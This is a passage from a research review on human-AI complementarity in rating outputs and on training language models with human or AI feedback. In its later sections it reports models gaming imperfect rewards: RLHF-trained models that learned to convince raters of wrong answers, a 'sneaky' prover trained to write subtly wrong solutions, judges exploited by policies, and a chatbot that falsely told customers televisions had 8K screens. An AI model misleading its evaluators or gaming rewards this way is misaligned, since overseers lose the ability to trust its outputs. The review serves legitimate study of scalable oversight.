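People received 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. They were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so the gain from complementarity was 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points, which raised the system's accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

Routing by confidence can't fix errors the AI makes confidently. By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people checked. Even perfect raters would have missed the other 125, so the system's accuracy could have risen only to about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so accuracy may be slightly lower on new ones.

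### Ten ways of showing the helper's work

Jain and colleagues found sentences on which people could beat the AI, then tested whether the AI could still help people with them. It might well not, because it was wrong on about 40% of these sentences. They split their raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the AI, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Assisted raters saw on-screen warnings that the output could be misleading.

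Showing raters the search results and the quotations the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences.

| Raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences | Overall | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) |

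The two right-hand columns show why the overall differences are small. Raters who saw the full output did much better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the evidence gained less when the AI was right but lost nothing measurable when it was wrong.

When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence score did clearly worse than unassisted raters. Raters who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse, but that difference could be due to chance. A tidy argument with citations gives raters much more reason to abandon their own view than a bare "Inaccurate" does.

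Raters who saw search results without selected quotations spent the most time but scored 68.7%, almost the same as unassisted raters. The debate group scored 64.9%. Raters in both groups did about as well as unassisted raters whether the AI was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the help. The debate screen had twice as much text as any other, and Google DeepMind had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

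The overall gain from evidence is somewhat uncertain. Its p-value is 0.023, which means that a difference at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if the help had no effect. With nine forms of help compared against no help, one such result by luck wouldn't be very surprising. The losses from the full output have p-values below 0.001, so they are much harder to attribute to luck.

Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance. In a further test, Jain's team offered to double raters' hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from about 61% to 67%. Raters who saw the full output still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus. This suggests that over-reliance wasn't just laziness, and that raters who were trying hard also found the AI's arguments convincing.

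### When a verdict is worth showing

Whether a form of help raises accuracy depends on how often the helper is right. The full output raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is right at least slightly more than half the time. It would look much more helpful on easier items than it did on these 280 sentences.

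The table shows what would happen if raters kept the accuracies above while the helper's own accuracy varied.

| Calculated accuracy | Helper right on 60.5% | Helper right on 75% | Helper right on 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters without help | 67% | 69% | 70% |
| Raters with evidence | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| Raters with full output | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| Helper alone | 60.5% | 75% | 88% |

When the helper is right 88% of the time, the full output beats evidence by about four points. If the company compared only assisted and unassisted raters, it would choose the full output, but it would do better still by using the helper alone. On these numbers, evidence gives the best result when the helper is right less than about 74% of the time, the full output is best between about 74% and 76%, and the helper alone is best above that.

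This calculation is rough, because items that are easy for the AI are also easier for people. (In the first round, people were right on 75.1% of the full set, not the 70% in the last column.) But it shows why the choice of help and the choice of items depend on each other. A verdict saves raters effort on items where the AI is usually right, which are the items where a company needs raters least.

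### How much of the gain came from practice

Jain and colleagues then collected enough additional ratings with evidence to take majority votes. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences and the majority on 84.5%. Using these votes for the low-confidence sentences brought the whole system to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when those sentences went to unassisted people.

The researchers acknowledge that practice, as well as the evidence, may have contributed to the extra two points. The unassisted ratings came from the first round, when many people were new to the task, whereas anyone from the earlier rounds could take part in the new one.

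A third round had four conditions, with about 470 people in each, all from the same pool of raters, who were by then more experienced. Unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more than the 73.3% that less experienced raters had achieved with evidence.

| Third round, majority votes on low-confidence sentences | Accuracy of the whole system |
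|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

About half of the earlier two-point gain therefore appeared without any help. Evidence no longer made a clear difference, and the display with verdicts and confidence scores lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

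Better raters have more to lose by following a helper that is wrong 40% of the time, and less to gain from its quotations if they have learned to find good sources themselves. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters leaving the pool rather than from practice. Either way, help that a company tested on newcomers may be useless or harmful for its regular raters a few months later.

Even when the raters had no help, combining them with the AI through routing was more accurate than the AI alone (87.7%) or the practised raters' majority vote (85.8%).

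### A wider range of tasks

Sentence-level fact-checking suits this approach because a person with a search engine can often find out whether a sentence is true. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on 1,886 items from nine sources, including exam questions, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone.

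The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the test items used for routing, and the majority vote of unassisted people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule was right on 69.3%, or about four more of the 952 items than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. The result is therefore no evidence that routing helped, though it makes a large gain from these routing rules unlikely.

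People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect router could have gained 8.9 points over the AI alone. The AI's confidence didn't identify these items. On the deception tasks, it distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The routing rules kept the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of items.

Xu's team tried two forms of help on the 191 items where the AI was least confident. In *top-2 assistance*, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 of these items that the team kept for testing, raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so raters could have done about as well by copying its first choice.

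Raters improved by 17.4 points when the AI's first choice was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the definition used here, because raters did no worse on the items where the first choice was wrong than they had without help. The second suggestion was sometimes right, which may explain why a wrong first choice did no visible harm, although the researchers also noticed that people tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second.

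In *subtask delegation*, the AI split each question into smaller ones, people answered the ones it was unsure about, and the AI combined the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about stories and 10 points on factual questions that needed a web search, but lowered it by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from at most about 30 items, so the exact sizes of these changes mean little.

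The failure on deception is more informative. Subtask delegation didn't improve accuracy on any of the three deception datasets. Given a conversation in which an assistant offers gardening advice, the AI produced subtasks about gardening. None involved checking whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so even a rater who answered every subtask correctly would not have learned whether it was.

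### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues tested similar help on their 3,957 safety-related items, which range from cultural knowledge to whether a household robot should carry out a dangerous instruction. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. They use "the committee's answer" to mean the most common answer among three people.

They define two quantities that measure what a combination could gain and lose:

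$$\Omega = \Pr(\text{people right, AI wrong}), \qquad R = \Pr(\text{people wrong, AI right}).$$

The *opportunity* $\Omega$ is the share of items on which switching from the AI's answer to the people's would correct an error, and the *risk* $R$ is the share on which it would introduce one.

A perfect router picks the right answer whenever either the AI or the people have it. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus $\Omega$, which equals the people's accuracy plus $R$. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$. If the people and the AI make the same mistakes, $\Omega$ and $R$ are both zero and the router gains nothing.

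The opportunity also depends on the correction rate, because

$$\Omega = \Pr(\text{AI wrong}) \times \text{correction rate}.$$

Help that lowers the correction rate therefore shrinks the opportunity, even if it makes raters more accurate overall.

This happened with both forms of help. In one, raters saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash helped with subtasks, as described in the first section. The table compares people given each form of help with unassisted people, using the same AI model's own answers to decide which items count as "AI wrong". An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the others.

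| | Sonnet, no help | Sonnet, three candidates | Gemini, no help | Gemini, subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Correction rate | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1%* | 13.2% | 8.0%* |
| Risk | 15.5% | 10.7%* | 14.2% | 6.9%* |
| Perfect router | 78.0% | 72.4%* | 76.6% | 71.4%* |

With subtasks, raters became two points more accurate, but the best possible result from combining their answers with Gemini's fell by about five points. The help would therefore slightly benefit a company that uses only the raters' answers, but hurt one that wants people to catch Gemini's mistakes.

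The loss also showed up on safety judgements. In one set of detailed robot plans, unassisted committees judged 89.7% of the unsafe tasks correctly. This fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. With either kind of help, then, committees missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms.

#### How the help misled people

Shi's team found that raters who chose from a list of candidate answers rarely picked the right one when the AI's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right. They picked it 11% of the time on a set of deception judgements and 16% of the time on choices between chatbot replies. The team had put the candidates in random order and hidden the AI's ranking and confidence, so the rationale for the wrong answer was presumably more persuasive.

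In one conversation, an assistant gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters chose the gold label, "deceptive". Sonnet's favoured answer was that the second message was truthful, which sounds reasonable if one ignores the first. Two of the three assisted raters chose that answer, even though their screen also showed the correct reading.

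On questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. The subtasks sometimes misled raters even when Gemini was right. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer and 60 years after a Danish producer. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only the steps. Each of the three raters started from a different filled-in fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

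Shi and colleagues picked the eating-disorder and film examples from the items where help changed individual ratings most, so the examples show how help can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

#### Routing by confidence

The opportunity for unassisted people was large, about 13% of items, but the routers captured little of it. Shi's team tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

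Sonnet's stated confidence partly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. In a pair with one of each, the right answer had the higher confidence 73% of the time. That isn't enough for routing to work well when the two sources are about equally accurate overall, because a router that switches too readily replaces right answers as well as wrong ones.

The worst failures were on safety and deception tasks, where a router that relied on agreement between repeated answers missed many of the useful human corrections. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer five times out of five. The router counted this agreement as certainty and kept the answer, so it missed 39 correct human refusals. Jain's threshold also didn't send confident errors like these to people.

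#### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because participants may not have been randomly assigned to conditions. For the robot tasks, only 11 people supplied all the unassisted ratings, compared with 43 for the subtasks. A few unusually good or bad raters could easily shift the result.

The study can't show which form of help is better, because Sonnet wrote the candidate answers and Gemini wrote the subtasks. Any difference could come from the model instead of the method.

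The assistants' lack of web search may also have affected the results. On a set of factual questions, the models could search when they answered alone but not when they assisted people. Seeing candidate answers lowered people's accuracy on these questions by 26 points. The drop probably reflects poor advice more than any general harm from showing candidates.

The researchers also describe two mistakes they caught in their own data. They had initially included older unassisted ratings, which gave the unassisted committees about seven people per question on one dataset instead of three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so help looked harmful, although the corrected data favoured it. On another dataset, their software discarded about a quarter of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers from raters who worked with subtasks. This error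 produced most of the subtasks' apparent benefit on that dataset. Either mistake would have been easy to miss in a study that reported only average accuracy.

### Why the three studies disagree

The formula $f\,(h-p)$ explains much of the difference between Jain's gain from routing and Xu's lack of one. Both studies looked at the items where the AI was least confident, and sending those items to people helps only if people are more accurate on them than the AI. In Jain's study, unassisted people were about 11 points more accurate. In Xu's, they were about 9 points less accurate, because questions that were hard for GPT-5-mini were usually even harder for members of the public.

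The studies also differ in how much harm a wrong suggestion could do. Without help, Jain's raters were right on 61.5% of the sentences the AI got wrong, and Shi's committees were right on about 36% of the items it got wrong, so both groups had correct judgements to lose by following bad advice. Xu's raters were right on only 28.4% of their hardest items without help. Bad advice does no harm to raters who would have been wrong anyway, which may be why Xu's raters showed no clear loss when the AI's first choice was wrong, whereas Shi's did with a similar kind of help.

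Shi's raters also saw help on every item, including those where the AI was confidently wrong. The other two studies tested help mainly on items where the AI was unsure, except in Jain's third round, which covered all the sentences. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may well also argue for it more convincingly. If so, studies limited to low-confidence items understate the harm verdicts would do if a company showed them on every item.

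### Is evidence safer than a verdict?

The best support for showing evidence without a verdict comes from Jain's second round, in which different groups rated the same sentences with help from the same model. On sentences the AI got wrong, raters shown only the evidence were right 64% of the time, compared with about 45% for raters shown the full output. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Si's earlier result with retrieved passages also supports this approach.

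The other two studies both found that raters benefited mainly when the AI was right, which is consistent with the idea that suggested answers cause problems. But neither study tested evidence on its own, so they can't show that it would have worked better on their tasks. Shi and colleagues call evidence on its own a promising starting point for future work.

Even if showing raters evidence is safer, it may not be harmless. When the AI was wrong, Jain's raters did slightly better with evidence than without it, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the true effect could be a loss of around five points. The evidence also came from a model that had learned from careful human fact-checks, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. A model trained to win approval might learn to select genuine quotations that support a false conclusion. Recchia's freelancers grew more confident in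 wrong answers after doing their own research, which shows that true statements can mislead people too.

A rater can use a web page to settle whether strawberries contain vitamin C, but many tasks, such as judging whether a new proof is valid or an assistant is being deceptive, have no comparable source to quote. The nearest equivalents, which nobody in these studies tried, might be a test that a programmer can run or the exact lines of a log that a rater should read.

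The choice matters more when a company combines several ratings. Suppose five raters vote on each of Jain's 280 sentences, and their mistakes are independent once we account for whether the AI is right. With evidence, most raters are right even when the AI is wrong, so voting raises overall accuracy from 73% to about 86%. With the full output, most raters are wrong when the AI is wrong, so voting lowers accuracy on those sentences, and overall accuracy rises only from 70% to about 75%. Voting therefore widens the gap between the two kinds of help from about three points to about eleven.

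The same figures show that, without help, about 47% of individual raters' errors were on sentences the AI also got wrong. The share was about 53% with evidence and about 72% with the full output. Adding more ratings made with the full output to the training data would mostly teach a model the AI's mistakes more consistently.

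## Experiments that train models on the feedback

Most of the experiments so far hold the outputs fixed and measure how well people judge them. Training on the judgements changes the outputs, and the new ones may contain errors unlike any the raters saw. Experiments that train a model on the feedback and compare its outputs with gold labels therefore give the most direct evidence about reliability. They are expensive, and most of those below save money on the raters or the gold labels.

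### A score that keeps rising

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is trained heavily on an imperfect reward. They couldn't afford to buy enough ratings from people, so they instead used a reward model that Ouyang's team had built, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, then optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller ones.

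At first, both scores rose. With more optimisation, the small reward model's score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell, a pattern researchers call *over-optimisation*.

The gold score followed a simple curve. Let $d$ measure how far the language model has moved from its starting point (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The simplest way to optimise is to sample $n$ answers and keep the one that the reward model likes best. The gold score is then

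$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the $d$ inside the brackets. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the small reward model's mistakes reduce it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Feedback that halved $\beta$ without changing $\alpha$ would double both the peak gold score and the amount of optimisation possible before the score starts to fall. Gao's team chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

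Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao's team found no explicit law for the amount of data, so a company can't use their results to predict how much it would gain by buying more ratings. Methods that skip the reward model and train directly on comparisons also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a curve of the same form for them, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score.

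Ordinary random mistakes can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the small reward model's score were the gold score plus ordinary random noise, optimising for it would still raise the gold score. If the noise had as much variance as the gold score, each extra point from the reward model would bring half a point of gold score. For the gold score to fall, the noise must have an unusual distribution, or the reward model must consistently overrate some kinds of output. The consistent biases that McAleese and colleagues thought critics might introduce could therefore do more harm in training than the random mistakes that critics remove.

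The gold score in this experiment came from a model that predicts contractors' preferences, so it measures a kind of approval rather than correctness. Treating that model as the truth also assumes that the raters are perfect. The curves show how much damage can result when a reward model imitates good raters imperfectly. An error that the raters themselves approve of lowers neither the gold score nor the reward model's score.

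### Training on hurried judgements

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for such errors on two tasks, with real people and real gold labels. For the story questions in QuALITY, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. For programming problems from the APPS collection, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, about 34 per problem.

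They trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on three sources of reward:

- For the story questions, a task-specific reward model learned from human verdicts on arguments in Khan's debate project.
- In a second run on the story questions, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers.
- For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so this rule imitated what they did.

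People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the story questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own tests.

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but approval rose in all of them.

| Before → after training | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
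|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Share of outputs that raters misjudged | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Missed-error rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Accepted-error rate (calculated) | up about 11 points | up about 8 points | up about 14 points |

The missed-error rate rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programs. After the task-specific training, raters were wrong on 58.5% of answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

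The bottom row follows from the first two if correctness stays the same. Accepting another wrong output raises both the approval rate and the share of misjudged outputs, while accepting another correct output raises the approval rate but lowers the misjudged share. Half the sum of the two changes is therefore the increase in accepted wrong outputs. On this calculation, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong outputs.

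Wen and colleagues calculated the missed-error rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rate can't have risen because training fixed the easy questions and left the hard ones. On these questions, training replaced wrong outputs with more convincing wrong outputs.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, and its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

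Wen and colleagues also trained models on the gold labels. Correctness rose, and the missed-error rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards, which suggests that those rewards caused most of the damage. But approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, training had improved the model's answers but not its arguments, and raters were often unsure. A developer who measured only approval would therefore have preferred the models trained on imperfect rewards, even though they had learned to mislead raters.

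Nobody in the study had an AI helper, so its results are evidence about training on unassisted judgements, or on imitations of them, and therefore about the problem a helper would have to solve.

### The dispute over the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found what they consider major bugs in its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

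The most serious problems affect the story questions. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the software cut each one to about 480. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and for about 88% they didn't. When they reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time.

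The reward models scored answers without access to the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check whether it was true. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these restrictions. An appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them, but the paper doesn't discuss what effect leaving it out might have.

For the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have rewarded dense code, which is harder for people to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, and they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of its result.

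They did rerun the story questions with the general reward model. With the original code, they reproduced the pattern that Wen's team had seen during training, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then made three changes:

1. They replaced Llama 2 with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts.
2. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model.
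3. They had the model reason before answering, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions.

Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. A further run used the new model and instructions but again withheld the story text. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but not why accuracy fell in the original experiment. The fall disappeared even when the text was still missing, so either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed it. Chandna and colleagues take this as a sign that the original result is fragile.

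They agree that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. But they doubt whether this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, where paid annotators give the ratings.

In a response published with the critique, Wen's team said the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. They meant a reward model without access to the article to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long text. They said they had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power for long ones. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

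The critique substantially weakens the story results as evidence about normal training. A model that can't see most of the story has little chance of earning more reward by being right, so almost the only way it can earn more is to argue better for its guesses. Wen's experiment shows that training under these conditions can produce answers that fool real people, but it is much weaker evidence about how training affects a model that could have found the correct answer.

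No people judged the rerun's outputs, so we don't know whether the remaining errors became harder to notice, which can happen even when accuracy rises by 23 points. The programming result now seems the stronger part of Wen's evidence, but it comes from only ten evaluators, and the test for whether their error rates rose was barely significant (p = 0.049).

In the rerun, supplying the story raised final accuracy from about chance to 72%, with the same model and instructions. But both the answering model and the reward model received the story, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better-informed feedback and how much from the answering model being able to read the text.

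### Training models to write checkable answers

A developer can train the model to write answers that are easier to judge, rather than helping raters judge them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems.

They first trained a model only to reach correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Even a perfect reward for correctness can therefore produce outputs that raters struggle to check.

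The alternative was a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. Each round went as follows:

1. The verifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions, learning to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover trained in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.
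3. The prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, joined the verifier's training data for the next round.

The training aimed to produce a helpful prover whose solutions are correct and accepted by the verifier, and a verifier that no similar prover can fool. In the notation used earlier, the verifier should have a high $s$ on the helpful prover's solutions and a low $m$ even on errors designed to raise $m$.

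Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. Contractors working under time pressure also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they could check these solutions about as well as those from before the training, and far more of the new ones were right.

The model trained only for correctness was still more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a *legibility tax*. They suggest that a developer might reduce it by letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to write up the solution for readers.

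Kirchner's result is one of the best for AI feedback, because both correctness and people's ability to check it improved. With Wen's models, correctness stayed flat and people got worse at checking it. But the two experiments used different rewards, which limits the comparison. The reward for Kirchner's prover was based partly on known answers, which a company doesn't have for the problems where it most needs help.

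Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. Contractors' accuracy then did not change significantly from round to round. These ratings came from a pilot study with design flaws, so they are weak evidence either way. The problems were easy and all came from one dataset, so it is unclear whether the method would work on problems the contractors couldn't solve themselves.

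The method's success also depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier's original training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although poorly chosen training settings could also be to blame. If they are right, a copy of the model may be a poor choice of helper both because the two share blind spots and because the model can more easily predict the copy's mistakes.

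The game also produces a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions. In the same flawed pilot study, contractors became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds. Critics could train on such a model's solutions, much as CriticGPT trained on bugs that contractors inserted.

### Feedback from AI alone

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the method of that name, which Anthropic developed to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harmful outputs. Anthropic also wanted to find out whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems. The method targeted harmlessness, though, and a harmless assistant can still get its facts wrong.

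*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The two methods performed about equally well. The AI rater didn't have to be stronger than the model being trained. Even when they were the same model, RLAIF produced better outputs than supervised training had.

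According to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), this comparison relied on human raters, so it shows that the raters' approval was similar, but not necessarily that correctness was. It is good evidence that AI ratings can cheaply replace human ratings without a loss that people notice.

How an AI rater's bias affects what the model learns is a key question in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods. Gao's curves suggest that even a small bias could matter if training optimizes heavily for the biased ratings.

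### Critics, rubrics and model judges

More recent methods try to make AI feedback better informed. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to write a critique of an answer before scoring it. For training data, they had a model write several critiques of each answer, with scores, and kept examples in which the scores agreed with the known preference. Their reward model was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate at picking preferred answers than standard reward models and model judges.

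Its critiques also helped correct faulty reasoning, which improved accuracy on reasoning problems by 2.5% to 3.2%. These are gains in judging and revising answers. Like the experiments in *Critique-RL*, which kept the answering model fixed, they don't show what a model would learn from training on the improved feedback.

A rubric splits the judgement of an answer into a list of criteria written for one prompt, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models used reference answers to write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for medical and science questions. These rubrics give the judge information from the reference answers that it might not have found alone.

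*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula for turning the verdicts into a reward. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, negative if the criterion describes something bad, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge says that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A hypothetical medical rubric might give 5 points for the right diagnosis, 2 for advising a follow-up visit and −3 for recommending a dangerous drug, with totals rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that gets the diagnosis right and avoids the drug but doesn't advise a follow-up scores (5 + 3)/10, or 0.8. An answer that gets the diagnosis wrong but advises a follow-up and avoids the drug still scores 0.5, and it gets full marks if the judge wrongly accepts the diagnosis. A rising rubric score can therefore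 mean that diagnoses are improving, that answers mention follow-up visits more often, or that the judge is missing more errors.

*Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on about 320 prompts, using Gemini 3 Flash to check its responses against an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria per prompt. The model's average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell. A check with new responses and a different judge pointed in the same direction but was inconclusive. The study had no separate gold label for response quality, so the scores do little to settle whether the responses really improved.

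Combining rubrics with checkable answers looks more promising. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a study in which a mixture of the two worked better than either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics when the final answer happens to be right. Checking the answer can't catch this kind of error, but it can catch wrong answers that a rubric alone might let through.

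In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared how judges performed when scoring fixed answers and when providing the reward for training. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

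The two kinds of trained judge agreed with the gold judge to a fairly similar degree on fixed answers, but they had very different effects when used in training. Models trained on the immediate judges' scores earned a rising training reward but a falling gold score, as in Gao's experiment. Giving these judges rubrics written by the gold judge didn't solve the problem. Models trained with the reasoning judges got high scores from the gold judge as well, but Liu and colleagues found that they did so by exploiting weaknesses that several model judges share.

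The high gold scores were therefore misleading. Liu's small judges had learned from the gold judge, so it wasn't an independent check. The experiment also gives reason for caution about every study that measures help on fixed outputs. Two sources of feedback can look almost equally accurate in such a study and still produce very different models, because training pushes a model toward the outputs that a judge gets wrong.

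### Assisted against unassisted feedback

The most direct test would train two copies of a model, one on human ratings made with AI help and one on human ratings made without it, and compare the two on gold labels. A non-exhaustive search found no such study.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes close, but uses a language model in place of the human raters. In its main task, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products. Only the chatbot can see all the products' features. After the conversation, the customer buys a product or leaves.

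One version of the chatbot learned from ratings that the simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the new television had the required 8K screen. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. The simulated outcome is a form of AI assistance because it gives the rater evidence about the chatbot's advice, though it doesn't suggest a verdict.

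The researchers knew the products' real features, so they could calculate how well each customer did. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while customers' real results fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. With ratings given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and real results both improved, and real results ended above zero. In one example, none of three televisions had an 8K screen. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on later ratings correctly said that none did.

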